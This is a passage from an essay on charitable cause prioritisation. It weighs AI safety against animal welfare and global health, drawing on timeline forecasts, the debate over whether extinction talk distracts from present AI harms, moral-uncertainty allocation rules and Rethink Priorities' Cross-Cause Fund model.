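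Both of these forecasts came before METR's estimate, and the later one deserves some scepticism for another reason. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. It finds that superforecasters underestimated progress most, AI experts also underestimated it, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. But 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* finds no group's forecasts especially reliable, and even AI that can do all office work would not immediately rebuild the world's farms. A donor should take the possibility of a transformation within a few years very seriously without planning as if it were certain.

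### What a programme is worth under different dates

The table shows how much of a programme's value remains under Lizka and West's strict rule, assuming the programme starts at the beginning of 2027, does the same amount of good every year, and achieves nothing more once AI has transformed the world.

| Transformation at the start of | Pays out over 3 years | Over 10 years | Over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
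| 2028 | 33% | 10% | 3% |
| 2032 | 100% | 50% | 17% |
| 2038 | 100% | 100% | 37% |
| 2050 | 100% | 100% | 77% |
| Each date equally likely | 83% | 65% | 33% |

Lizka and West also mention a simpler rule, which is to cut the value of later effects by about 10% a year. It gives similar results to the last row: 81%, 59% and 29%. The choice of rule affects how real campaigns are valued. In one estimate of Anima International's work in Poland, company pledges stayed relevant for a median of 37 years. Lizka and West's alternative assumptions reduced this to 9 years.

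The losses are larger when a programme takes longer to have an effect. *Animal advocates should respond to transformative AI maybe arriving soon* notes that many corporate campaigns take three to five years to make a difference. A campaign that took three years to have any effect and then helped hens for ten would keep none of its value if the transformation came in 2028, 20% if it came in 2032, 80% in 2038 and all of it in 2050. If the four dates were equally likely, it would keep half its value on average.

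Hazo (2025), in *What Animal Interventions are Fast Enough for Short AI Timelines?*, finds that some animal interventions take effect much faster than others. A slaughterhouse can install a new stunning machine and use it immediately. Converting a farm from cages takes months or years. Breeding enough slower-growing chickens could also take years, because farmers must first build up several generations of breeding stock.

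Many faster programmes do less good in total, so speed alone does not make a programme better. *Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending* models a funder choosing between fast and slow programmes. In one example, the best fast programme does five times as much good as the slow one in its first year but only a quarter as much over the long run. The slow programme is therefore better as long as it keeps more than 25% of its value. In the table's last row, a thirty-year programme keeps 33%, so it would be slightly better than the fast one, but it would be much worse if the transformation came in 2028 or 2032.

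### Why bednets are a special case

Bednets last about three years, so unless advanced AI arrives almost immediately, it may seem irrelevant to buying them. An employee of the Against Malaria Foundation wrote in *Are AGI timelines ignored in EA work on other cause areas* that AGI timelines made no difference to their daily work.

But most of the benefit comes after the net has worn out, because a child who avoids malaria may live for decades. Grilo, commenting on Lizka and West's review, calculated how much benefit would remain if a donor ignored everything after a certain date. Saving a person with 70 years left to live would keep only 7% of its benefit if the donor counted the first five years, and 14% if the donor counted the first ten. For a programme that gives shrimp producers stunning equipment, the corresponding shares would be 34% and 84%.

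The strict rule makes little sense for a saved life, though, because a child keeps benefiting from being alive after the economy changes, whereas a company can abandon a pledge. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone in five years and that the child would otherwise have 60 healthy years. The expected benefit is 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 5 = 54.5 years, or 91% of the full 60. If AI cures diseases or lengthens lives, keeping the child alive until then is even more valuable. Short timelines are therefore a much weaker objection to bednets than to slow campaigns for changes that later events could undo.

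### Whether a large discount is enough

Several readers thought Rethink Priorities had argued against a claim that was too easy to refute. One argued that AI might remove 50% to 90% of the value of other work without making it useless, and that this would still justify moving a lot of money.

The earlier break-even figures support this reader's view. When only the next few generations count, an AI project has to remove about 9.6 basis points of extinction risk per $1 billion to match work on hens at Rethink Priorities' weights. If the hen work loses half its value, that figure falls to 4.8, and if it loses 90%, to about 1. A common guess for AI safety is 1 to 10 basis points, so discounting the hen work this much could reverse the ranking. But safety research that takes ten years to produce results could arrive too late, so AI projects need a discount too.

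Another critic thought AI work was so important that it almost always outweighed the alternatives, so it would hardly matter to a donor whether AI also makes the alternatives less valuable. The researchers doubted that AI work outweighs them so consistently.

Clatterbuck also rejected the milder view that the value of other work should be cut by a standard discount, such as 50%, because AI can make some present projects more valuable. For example, limits on buying the ingredients for biological weapons do only modest good while most would-be attackers lack the knowledge to make them. If AI supplies that knowledge, the limits become much more important.

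Nuclear work could gain in the same way. Suppose a project would cut the yearly risk of nuclear war by a fixed fraction for 30 years, but AI ends the danger after five. The project then keeps 17% of its value. If AI triples the yearly risk during those five years, by exposing hidden missiles or causing false alarms, the project keeps 50%, and if AI raises the risk sixfold, the project loses nothing. Nobody knows how much AI will change the risk, but a donor who counts only the lost years will undervalue the project.

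The critic replied that a project chosen without AI in mind will rarely look much better once AI is taken into account. That is probably right for the average project, so a donor has to search for the exceptions. Chris Conrad (2026), who makes grants for alternatives to meat, thinks most funders outside AI have barely started looking (*Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are*). Conrad's example is that if AI speeds up the science of cultivated meat, regulation may become the main obstacle, which makes campaigning for better rules more valuable.

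A reader asked why someone who expects AI to transform the world so soon would keep making grants in another field. Conrad had wondered about this for months, and answered that most grantmakers know their own field best and would be less useful in AI. That is a reasonable defence of staying in a career, but a much weaker one for the donor with $10,000, whose money can move to another field without retraining.

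## The charge that talk of extinction draws attention from present harms

Some critics reject the ranking itself, not just the numbers behind it. Two of the best known are Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies the harms of AI, and Émile Torres, a philosopher who once worked among existential risk researchers. The critics make four claims, which are easy to run together:

- Talk of extinction takes attention and money away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions, misinformation and loss of privacy.
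- Known dangers, such as nuclear war and climate change, are more credible than an AI takeover.
- The probabilities are guesses that people present as if they were measurements.
- The people who set the priorities gain from them.

Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the rest, because a person who profits from a warning may still be right, and a real danger may still get too much attention.

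### How the distraction is supposed to work

A 2023 editorial in *Nature* argued that talk of an AI doomsday encourages countries to race one another and lets a narrow group of technology executives dominate the debate about regulation. Gebru has called the talk a diversion by people who are investing heavily in AI. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) turns such complaints into an explicit argument. In that argument, extinction talk distracts people from present harms in four ways: it increases hype and investment, gives executives more influence over policy, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about systems that do not exist yet.

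Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence that talk of extinction causes any of these effects. The success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment. In 2024 California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed one on catastrophic risks. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs are real, since removing biased text from a model's training data may reduce discrimination without making extinction less likely. One of them, Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, so it helps that other researchers have tested the claim directly.

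### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. All were American except 1,500 British people in the second experiment. One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's survival, each with a short introduction. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, or how much they would matter.

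The table shows how reading the extinction headlines changed people's ratings of immediate harms, compared with the control group. If the headlines distracted people from those harms, the numbers should be negative.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
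| Their impact (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the +0.18 is statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. The −0.42 falls just short of significance. It is the only sign of distraction, and it did not recur in the larger third study. The headlines made people think AI more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Even so, participants in the third study rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

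Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for criticising AI hype, admitted in response to the paper that he had been "wrong about the distraction argument". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* quotes him saying he had changed his mind more than a year earlier, partly because campaigners on AI safety and AI ethics had often benefited from each other's work.

Reading five headlines differs from living through years of news coverage, however. Some psychologists think people have a "finite pool of worry", so a new fear pushes out an old one. *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 1,858 British people before the pandemic and again in June 2020, and found little sign that concern about climate change had fallen. But *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* cites other evidence that online discussion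 of climate change and attention to news about it did fall. People can apparently stay worried about a problem while giving it less attention.

Surveys of attitudes also can't show what happens to budgets or laws. Suppose the staff of a foundation with $10 million are equally worried about extinction and about biased hiring software. If they give $8 million to research on extinction, only $2 million is left for work on bias, even though nobody's concern has changed. Legislators' time is limited too. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people perceive AI, similarly argues that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open the effects on funding and regulation.

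### What happened to laws and money

American states still legislate mainly about AI issues other than extinction. They passed 144 new AI laws in 2025, according to MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy*, and the two best-known AI safety laws, in California and New York, were a tiny share of them. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) counts close to 100 bills on chatbots in 34 states. At least a dozen became law, far more than in any other category of AI legislation. Nobody knows what legislators would have done if they had never heard of AI extinction, but talk of it has not stopped them from acting on more immediate concerns.

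Enthusiasm for AI may hinder efforts to deal with its harms more than fear of extinction does. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) examined reports by AI committees in 18 states and found that the committees consistently emphasised AI's benefits over its risks. Their discussion of risks tended to be brief and vague.

Warning people about extinction may not be the best way to win support for rules to prevent it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and messages about existential risk had the least in every demographic group. The researchers want stronger AI rules, and they tested how well the messages persuade, not whether talk of extinction draws attention from present harms. Even so, their result gives people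 who fear extinction a reason to talk more about those harms.

There is more reason to suspect that money has been diverted. *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), from AlgorithmWatch, cites $336 million that Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, directed to alignment-focused AI safety research. But some safety research also helps with present problems. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a literature review, found a great deal of work on practical faults in existing systems. In November 2023, after the surge of publicity about extinction, ten other American philanthropies announced more than $200 million to address present harms.

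The $336 million came at the expense of work on bias or privacy only if it would otherwise have gone there. A funder that compares causes in the way described here might well have spent it on malaria, pandemics or farm animals instead. Work on extinction risk may therefore be crowding out other causes mainly within effective altruism. *The soul of EA is in trouble*, an essay on a forum for the movement, describes a "tidal wave" of people who used to call themselves effective altruists and now say only that they work on AI safety. Work to help caged hens has few other large funders, so this shift could harm it more than it harms campaigns against biased software.

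### Known dangers and uncertain numbers

Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, calls the claim that AI could escape control and destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative". In a 2023 essay in the magazine Noema, Blake Richards and three colleagues argued that making AI extinction a global priority would probably distract people from more pressing matters such as climate change, nuclear war and pandemics.

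Greenwood (2026), in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, makes the point through satire, imagining a country that stops paying aviation engineers to study drones hitting passenger jets and instead pays bloggers large sums to think about superintelligent dogs that grow thumbs and use drones to wipe out life on Earth. Greenwood adds the caption "it's actually just basic bayesian inference", mocking people who use the language of probability to make a fantasy sound rigorous.

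The satire works only if an AI takeover is about as likely as its scenario about dogs, which is disputed. Nuclear war is a better understood danger, but its chance of ending civilisation is still hard to measure. Grilo's and 80,000 Hours' estimates of that chance differ by a factor of about 170,000.

Forecasts matter just as much in arguments about nearer harms. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026; first released December 2025) used language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI between 2018 and March 2026. The models compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments, then looked for the root disagreements, those that would remain if the others were settled.

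| Type of root disagreement | Extinction | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
| How causes lead to effects | 40.1% | 37.8% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 47.8% |
| Present facts | 19.0% | 7.5% |
| Values | 11.1% | 6.7% |

The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both consider extinction unacceptable, but their forecasts differ. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, with defences keeping pace, while Yampolskiy thinks permanent control is impossible and one failure could be final. Critics often describe job losses as one of the real problems that talk of extinction obscures, yet differing forecasts accounted for a larger share of the disagreement about jobs than of that about extinction.

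These percentages depend on how language models sorted the arguments, although human coders checked a sample. The guests were also mostly discussing what AI would do, not who should decide which problems get money. Koçak and colleagues therefore give little reason to think that Gebru or Torres would accept the longtermist ranking if they shared longtermists' forecasts.

False precision is a stronger objection to ranking the causes than to taking the danger from AI seriously. A donor who refuses to name a probability still has to choose, and giving all $10,000 to hens implies that AI is too unlikely to cause a catastrophe, or too hard to make safer, for work on AI safety to deserve any of the money. But guesses about how much risk a billion dollars would remove differ by a factor of 1,000 or more, so a ranking that depends on one of them should be given little confidence.

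### Who gains from the priorities

Gebru (2022), in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*, argued that effective altruism was driving the AI research agenda and creating a race to build harmful systems in the name of safety. The movement has had financial ties to AI companies for years. According to Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, Open Philanthropy reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Time magazine found deep ties to effective altruism among Anthropic's early staff and funders.

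Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and expects its planned stock market listing to bring the effective altruism movement billions of dollars. That description goes further than the evidence, since Scribner notes that neither Dario Amodei nor Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, has identified as an effective altruist. The listing could still make some of the movement's donors much richer.

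Torres also mentions Sam Bankman-Fried, a major donor to the movement who is now in prison for fraud, and the $18.5 million that one of the movement's organisations spent on a grand house near Oxford. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) argues that the movement's money increasingly goes to other effective altruists. It notes that Manifund, which raises money for the movement's projects, recently hired Caroline Ellison, who was convicted in the same fraud. These cases are good reasons to question the movement's judgement about money and people, but they are not evidence about whether AI is dangerous.

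The financial incentives also conflict. People who earn their living from AI safety research gain if donors think the danger is great. Anthropic shareholders gain if the company grows, and would lose money if governments stopped it from building more powerful models. A movement that includes both groups could exaggerate the danger and still resist the strongest measures against it.

Some of the sharpest criticism of effective altruism now comes from people who want AI stopped. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) argues that the movement has become too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future over to AI. Williams fears it will do too little to prevent extinction and wants humanists to take the lead, whereas Gebru objects that the movement talks about extinction too much. In the same magazine as Williams, Dan Hendrycks warns that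 utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to fill the cosmos with blissful AIs.

Conflicts of interest are a reason to look for independent evidence about other causes as well as AI. The Humane League's figure for hens and the study favouring resilient foods also came from people with a stake in the answer.

### The attacks of September 2026

In September 2026, after several AI leaders called for slower development, the Trump administration began attacking effective altruism by name. The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Emil Michael, one of its under secretaries, called the ideology behind AI safety "pretty dystopian". David Sacks, an adviser to the president, accused groups linked to the movement of belonging to a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that pushes for tougher regulation. Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world "a hoax".

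Gebru and Torres had attacked effective altruism for years, but the Trump administration objects to it for very different reasons. Critics concerned with present harms usually want governments to do more about bias and privacy, while the administration is trying to avoid AI regulation. According to *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026), the administration fears losing ground to China and worries that slower AI development could lower share prices. It therefore also has an interest in whether people believe the danger is serious, and calling the danger a hoax does not show that it is small.

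The attacks do not seem to have reassured the public. Nolan and Forlini cite a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and report that hostility to AI appears to have grown since the attacks began.

Defenders reply that much of the movement's money still goes to global health. Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, credits the movement with saving about 340,000 lives through charities that GiveWell supports. She adds that people who think AI is more likely than not to kill everyone are a loud minority, even within AI safety, and that most of the safety researchers she knows work on concrete problems such as cybersecurity. These points are a good answer to the claim that effective altruists care only about AI or about one another, but they do not show that the money spent on AI is well spent.

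### Justice, politics and institutions

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes a deeper disagreement, in which safety researchers treat AI as a problem of control and ethics researchers treat it as a problem of justice. A system can be under control and still be unjust, for example when it helps a government deny poor people their benefits.

*Whose Safety?* (2026), which examines AI safety's neglect of anti-Black harm, applies this criticism to the safety policies of leading AI companies. The policies specify when a company must act to prevent a catastrophe, but they do not impose the same duties for present harms. The paper draws on work by Gebru and Torres, who group effective altruism and longtermism with transhumanism and several other movements, trace this group of ideas to the eugenics tradition, and compare its visions of utopia and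 apocalypse to those of a religion. If they are right, donors should be wary of letting the same small group define a good future for everyone. But an idea's history does not show whether it is true, and people can fear an AI catastrophe without wanting to enhance humanity or settle space.

Critics from poorer countries make a related complaint. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* quotes the charge that rich countries' focus on existential risk means "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering". Its example is misinformation in Kenya, which was doing damage before modern chatbots existed.

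Ranking causes by what the next dollar achieves can also make political change look worse than it is, since a campaign for a new law may achieve nothing until enough people join it. The ranking leaves the choice of cause to whoever has the money. Hens cannot take part in that choice, and people at risk of malaria have no say in whether a donor in California funds bednets or AI research.

Effective altruists reply that their method often recommends work to change policies and laws, as cage-free campaigns do. Olvera lists support for housing reform, removing lead from paint, and banning the pesticides most often used in suicides, a policy that cut suicides in Sri Lanka by about 70%. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* urges the movement to work on concentration of power and on AI's effects on public debate. These examples show that the method can rank institutional reforms, at least when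 someone can estimate what they would achieve. They do not answer the complaint that wealthy donors choose which reforms to fund.

Justice can also require payments that do less good than the money could do elsewhere. If a company's software wrongly cuts off a thousand people's benefits, the company owes them compensation, even if spending the money on bednets would save more lives. The donor with $10,000 may have no such debt and be free to ask where the money would do the most good, but someone who grew rich from AI shares may first have to ask whether they owe anything to the people AI has harmed.

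## Dividing a budget between the causes

A donor who owes no one compensation, but is unsure how much a hen counts morally or how likely AI is to end civilisation, could give something to each cause. One reason is that returns diminish, so the best cause for the first $10 million may not be the best for the next. Another is that someone who finds several moral views plausible may not want to base the whole budget on one of them.

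Running out of good opportunities is a problem only for large sums, as an example in Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* shows. The Donor Compass is an online tool that suggests how to split a donation based on the user's beliefs. In the example, a donor cares about people in every future century, gives animals no weight and follows expected value. For a budget of $10 million, the tool suggests giving everything to Sentinel Bio, a fund that works against pandemics. For $100 million, it suggests $60 million for Sentinel Bio and $40 million for a nuclear risk fund, because each grant to one fund makes the next grant there slightly less valuable.

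A donor with $10,000 will not use up any fund's best opportunities, so their main reason to split the money between causes is uncertainty about moral views.

### Two moral views and three rules

Suppose a foundation with $10 million is torn between two worldviews, meaning sets of moral and factual assumptions used together to score causes. It has 80% credence, or degree of belief, in a view that counts only the near term, and 20% in a longtermist view. The views score each $1 million like this:

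| | Near-term view (80%) | Longtermist view (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hens | 10 | 10 |
| AI safety | 5 | 1,000,000 |

One rule is to weight each score by the foundation's credence in the view that produced it, add up each cause's weighted scores, and fund the cause with the highest total. Hens get 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 10 = 10, and AI safety gets 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1,000,000 = 200,004, so all the money goes to AI safety. The longtermist view's score for AI safety is so large that this would still happen if the foundation gave that view only one chance in 100,000 of being right.

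That result is right if both views use the same unit of value, because it is then ordinary expected value. But a point on one view may not be worth the same as a point on the other.

The foundation could instead divide the money in proportion to its credence in each view, giving $8 million to hens and $2 million to AI safety. This rule ignores how much better one cause is than the other under each view. Spending on hens is only twice as good as spending on AI safety under the near-term view, but AI safety is 100,000 times as good under the longtermist view.

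A bargain takes some account of that difference. In Nash bargaining, named after the mathematician John Nash, the foundation picks the split that maximises the product of the two views' scores, each raised to the power of its credence. If hens get *h* million dollars, the product is

(50 + 5*h*)^0.8 × (10,000,000 − 999,990*h*)^0.2

which is highest when *h* is about 6. The near-term view gives up $2 million compared with the previous rule because it thinks AI safety is fairly good anyway. Multiplying all the longtermist scores by a billion would multiply every possible product by the same factor, so it would not change the split.

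| Rule | Hens | AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise credence-weighted value | $0 | $10 million |
| Give each view its share | $8 million | $2 million |
| Bargain | $6 million | $4 million |

The bargain also depends on what happens if the views fail to agree. The calculation above assumes that nobody then spends anything. If each view would spend its own share, neither could gain by moving money between these two causes, and the split would stay at $8 million and $2 million. But if each view thought a third project was 95% as good as its own favourite, both would do better by putting the whole $10 million into that project. The philosopher Harry Lloyd has developed a theory along these lines, in which each moral view owns part of a person's resources and can trade with the others.

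Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant write in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars by something like the share rule, but that no earlier account of moral uncertainty supports it. Rethink Priorities' *Metanormative Methods* also covers voting and the option of following only the theory that seems most likely, which here would give hens the whole budget.

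In practice, the views' numbers can differ by far more. In another of Rethink Priorities' examples, Sentinel Bio scores about 10³¹ under a longtermist view with 20% credence, and the health charities' fund scores about 20,000 under a more sceptical view with 80% credence. Maximising credence-weighted value gives all $10 million to Sentinel Bio, whereas the share rule gives it $2 million.

### How the Cross-Cause Fund works

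In May 2026 Rethink Priorities launched the Cross-Cause Fund, which pools donations and divides them with the same model. At launch it covered two funds for global health, three for animals, and one each for AI, nuclear weapons and biosecurity.

For each fund, the researchers simulate a range of possible results from extra money. They sort the effects into six periods: 0–5 years from now, 5–10, 10–20, 20–100, 100–500 and beyond 500. They also calculate each result under eight risk profiles. One uses the estimates unadjusted, and another gives almost no weight to the most optimistic few per cent of outcomes. A third, described in Rethink Priorities' *Data Viewer (user guide) for Donor Compass and Cross-Cause Fund*, counts every harm five times.

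Each worldview then combines a risk profile with weights for the different kinds of benefit and the different periods. For example, the GiveWell fund's data include 11,706 years of life saved in the first five years, and 910, 325 and 65 in the next three periods. Under a worldview that weights the four periods at 1, 0.95, 0.85 and 0.7, these total about 12,900. Adding the fund's effects on illness and income gives the final score.

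The launch version had 14 worldviews. Five of them, with 30% of the total credence, gave no weight to anything more than 100 years away because nobody can foresee it. The model divided an assumed budget of $200 million in steps of $2 million, lowering a fund's score each time it received money. It did this separately under nine rules for combining worldviews, then took a weighted average of the results.

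Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* explains that the organisation favours bargaining rules, partly because they stop one extreme view from taking the whole budget. But averaging the results of nine rules is a version of the share rule, applied to rules instead of moral views. Someone who rejects the share rule for moral views has little reason to accept it for rules.

### The split, and what has changed since launch

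At launch, about 46% of the money went to animal welfare. Rethink Priorities attributes this to the number of animals that can suffer, the low cost of helping each one, and results that are easier to observe than those of work on catastrophic risks. Animal welfare does not get all the money because some worldviews value future people highly, others give animals little weight, and health programmes can absorb more money before their returns fall.

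In August 2026 a reader of the Rethink Priorities announcement objected that animals were getting 2.5 times as much as human welfare, and AI twice as much as human welfare. Those ratios work out to about 45% for animals, 36% for AI and 18% for human welfare, which leaves nothing for biosecurity or nuclear weapons. The reader was probably counting those two as part of AI. If so, the split had barely changed since May.

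The model itself has changed more. Comparing the launch version with Rethink Priorities' later description gives these differences:

| | At launch | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for combining worldviews | Nine | Six |
| How AI affects other work | One discount for every fund outside AI | A multiplier for each fund, which can be above 1, with extinction risk handled separately |
| Effects in later periods | One discount per period | Separate discounts for effects that fade and for cluelessness |
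| Animals | One weight per species | A probability that the species matters morally, and a weight if it does |

The fund's first round distributed more than $700,000, following the recommended split. That is about a third of one $2 million step, so the amount was far too small to exhaust any of the eight funds. Dividing it made sense only because the worldviews disagree, or because Rethink Priorities expects much more money to follow.

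### Why a larger AI discount barely helped AI

The launch version cut the scores of all funds outside AI safety by 40%, to allow for the chance that AI causes a catastrophe or makes their work obsolete. To arrive at the figure, Marcus Davis, who leads Rethink Priorities, informally asked several people who work on AI or on comparing causes, including some at AI companies, and combined their answers with personal judgement. Davis said the figure did not come from a rigorous model.

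One reader doubted that 46% for animals could be right when AI was advancing so quickly. Davis replied that raising the discount to 90% would not give AI much more money and would reduce the total for catastrophic risks, because the discount also applies to biosecurity and nuclear weapons.

The scores in Rethink Priorities' worked examples suggest why. They are based on a March 2026 dataset and a worldview that counts only humans, so they do not reproduce the launch split.

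| Fund | Score at face value | Score if the most optimistic outcomes count for almost nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 1.12 × 10³¹ | −5.18 × 10²⁹ |
| Nuclear weapons | 1.11 × 10³¹ | −5.21 × 10²⁹ |
| AI safety | 1.10 × 10³⁰ | −2.71 × 10³¹ |
| GiveWell | 20,024 | 19,796 |

At face value, a 90% cut would leave the biosecurity fund with a score of 1.12 × 10³⁰, still just ahead of AI safety for the first grant. In the last column, the AI fund's score is negative because, without its best outcomes, the possible harm outweighs the good. GiveWell's score would stay positive after a 90% cut, so a donor with that attitude to risk would still prefer GiveWell to the AI fund.

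A reader who wants the model to favour AI therefore has to dispute the estimates for AI grants or the attitudes to risk, not just the discount. Davis hopes to replace the 40% with a figure from a formal survey, and accepts that nuclear and biological risks may need their own discounts, since an AI catastrophe could happen through either.

### The weakest inputs

Rethink Priorities lists the division of extinction risk between AI, biological and nuclear causes as one of the model's most uncertain inputs, and warns that small changes to it can move a lot of money. In the face-value scores, biosecurity beats nuclear weapons by only about 1%, but that was enough to win it the whole budget in the $10 million example. Rethink Priorities therefore says on its *Cross-Cause Fund* page that it is less confident in the split among the three catastrophic risk funds than in the other splits.

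The same scores make the nuclear fund ten times as cost-effective as the AI fund. This result is very hard to reconcile with the views of Ord and Shulman, who both rank AI far above nuclear war. A high chance that AI grants backfire could explain much of the difference, but a donor who follows the model should know how much the result depends on that chance.

Duffy, who works on the model, acknowledges that it largely assumes a time of perils. She chose this assumption partly because it makes the far future easier to calculate and partly because many people in the field believe it. In the earlier example, moving from constant risk to a time of perils made a year's safety about 1,640 times as valuable. Leaving out constant risk therefore favours the catastrophic risk funds in every worldview that counts the far future.

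Grilo objected that the model includes effects more than 500 years away but leaves out soil animals on the grounds that their welfare is too uncertain. Duffy answered that researchers already have methods for modelling extinction risk and mostly agree that reducing it is good, whereas nobody knows whether a change in farmland helps or harms soil animals. This is a fair reason to leave them out of a first version, but it is less persuasive as a defence of the result, because people who agree that extinction is bad can still be wrong about what happens in 500 years.

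Other choices are close to arbitrary. One risk profile starts to discount outcomes at the 97.5th percentile, and Rethink Priorities says a different threshold would have produced different results. Small changes in the weights for shrimps and insects can also shift large sums of money, because the funds can help so many of them. The organisation is preparing an analysis of how much each input affects the results.

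### Who built the model

Nick Laing, a frequent commenter on the EA Forum, was more concerned about who chose the model's numbers than about any single number. By Laing's count, half of the research team had been strong advocates for animals and none had a special interest in global health. Laing argued that in a model with perhaps hundreds of judgement calls, even honest researchers could drift towards the conclusions they already favoured. Laing made this criticism despite thinking that animal welfare should get far more of the movement's money than it does.

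Davis replied that Laing had the wrong list, and that the project's leader began in global health. Davis had heard people from each of the three causes complain that Rethink Priorities was too friendly to at least one of the others, and asked critics to point to specific inputs they thought were wrong. Checking the inputs is a better test of the model, but few outsiders have time to check them all. A competing model from another group would help more, and both Laing and Davis would like to see one.

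Rethink Priorities' own funding further complicates its recommendations. It discloses that it has received grants from the organisations behind six of the eight funds it recommends, but says it makes its own estimates of their cost-effectiveness and plays no part in their decisions.

### What large funders do

Coefficient Giving has long practised worldview diversification, which means setting aside money for several worldviews instead of backing only the one that looks best. Its spending on AI has grown quickly all the same. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, its commitments were:

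| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, security and building up the field | $168 million | $351 million | On track for over $1 billion |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million so far |

It committed $352 million to the AI work in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in the whole of 2025. Coefficient Giving directed a little over $1 billion across all its causes in 2025.

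Global health funding has grown just as sharply. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving raised that year's commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion (*Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion*, 2026). To spend that much, it lowered its standard for global health and wellbeing grants from one year of healthy life per $50 to one per $100. Earlier in the year, GiveWell had lowered its own standard by a quarter. By the central estimate for cage-free campaigns, they are about 90 times as cost-effective as a health grant that only just meets Coefficient Giving's new standard, compared with 45 times under the old one.

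Coefficient Giving tries to divide money among causes it can measure in the same unit so that the last dollar does about as much good in each. Economists would recommend this method, and it requires no bargaining between moral views. Two of the organisation's leaders disagree about whether diversification adds anything to it. One sees GiveWell's well-evidenced grants as a modestly useful balance to riskier work on policy and research, while the other thinks the cost-effectiveness standard already accounts for that. But a price for a year of healthy life doesn't determine how much to pay to reduce extinction risk by a basis point, so it can't settle how much should go to AI.

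Advisers have changed their priorities more than funders have. 80,000 Hours used to steer people towards a wide range of problems, but in 2025 it decided to focus on helping them make the arrival of advanced AI go well. Its advice now covers AI much more than animal suffering, whereas the Cross-Cause Fund directs nearly half of each donation to animals. Both groups started from similar ideas about doing good, and much of the difference comes from how they treat uncertainty.

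More money is probably coming. Coefficient Giving expects large increases in giving, but says they depend on some extremely volatile assets and may never happen. In *GiveWell just announced the biggest grant in its history*, the founder of the donor advisory Ultra Philanthropy refers to an "AI windfall" and argues that lower standards at GiveWell make it easier for donors to find better opportunities elsewhere. If staff who grow rich from Anthropic's planned stock market listing give mostly to AI safety, the best opportunities in that field will be funded sooner, and other causes will look better to everyone else.

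### The case for a single cause

Rethink Priorities argues that backing one cause requires extremely high confidence about moral weights, risk and the effects of one's actions. *We should be more uncertain about cause prioritization*, also from Rethink Priorities, adds that different rules for combining moral views give sharply different advice even when people agree on the facts. These are strong reasons against giving all the world's money to one cause, but much weaker reasons for a person with $10,000 to divide it between causes.

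A small donor adds to what others have already given. Suppose a donor with $10,000 thinks AI safety, global health and farm animals should each get a third of all donations, and that other people give $1 billion to each of the first two and $300 million to farm animals. Giving the whole $10,000 to farm animals would do the most to move the totals toward an equal split, while dividing it equally would leave them almost as far from one as before. Someone can therefore think the movement as a whole should diversify and still give to only one cause.

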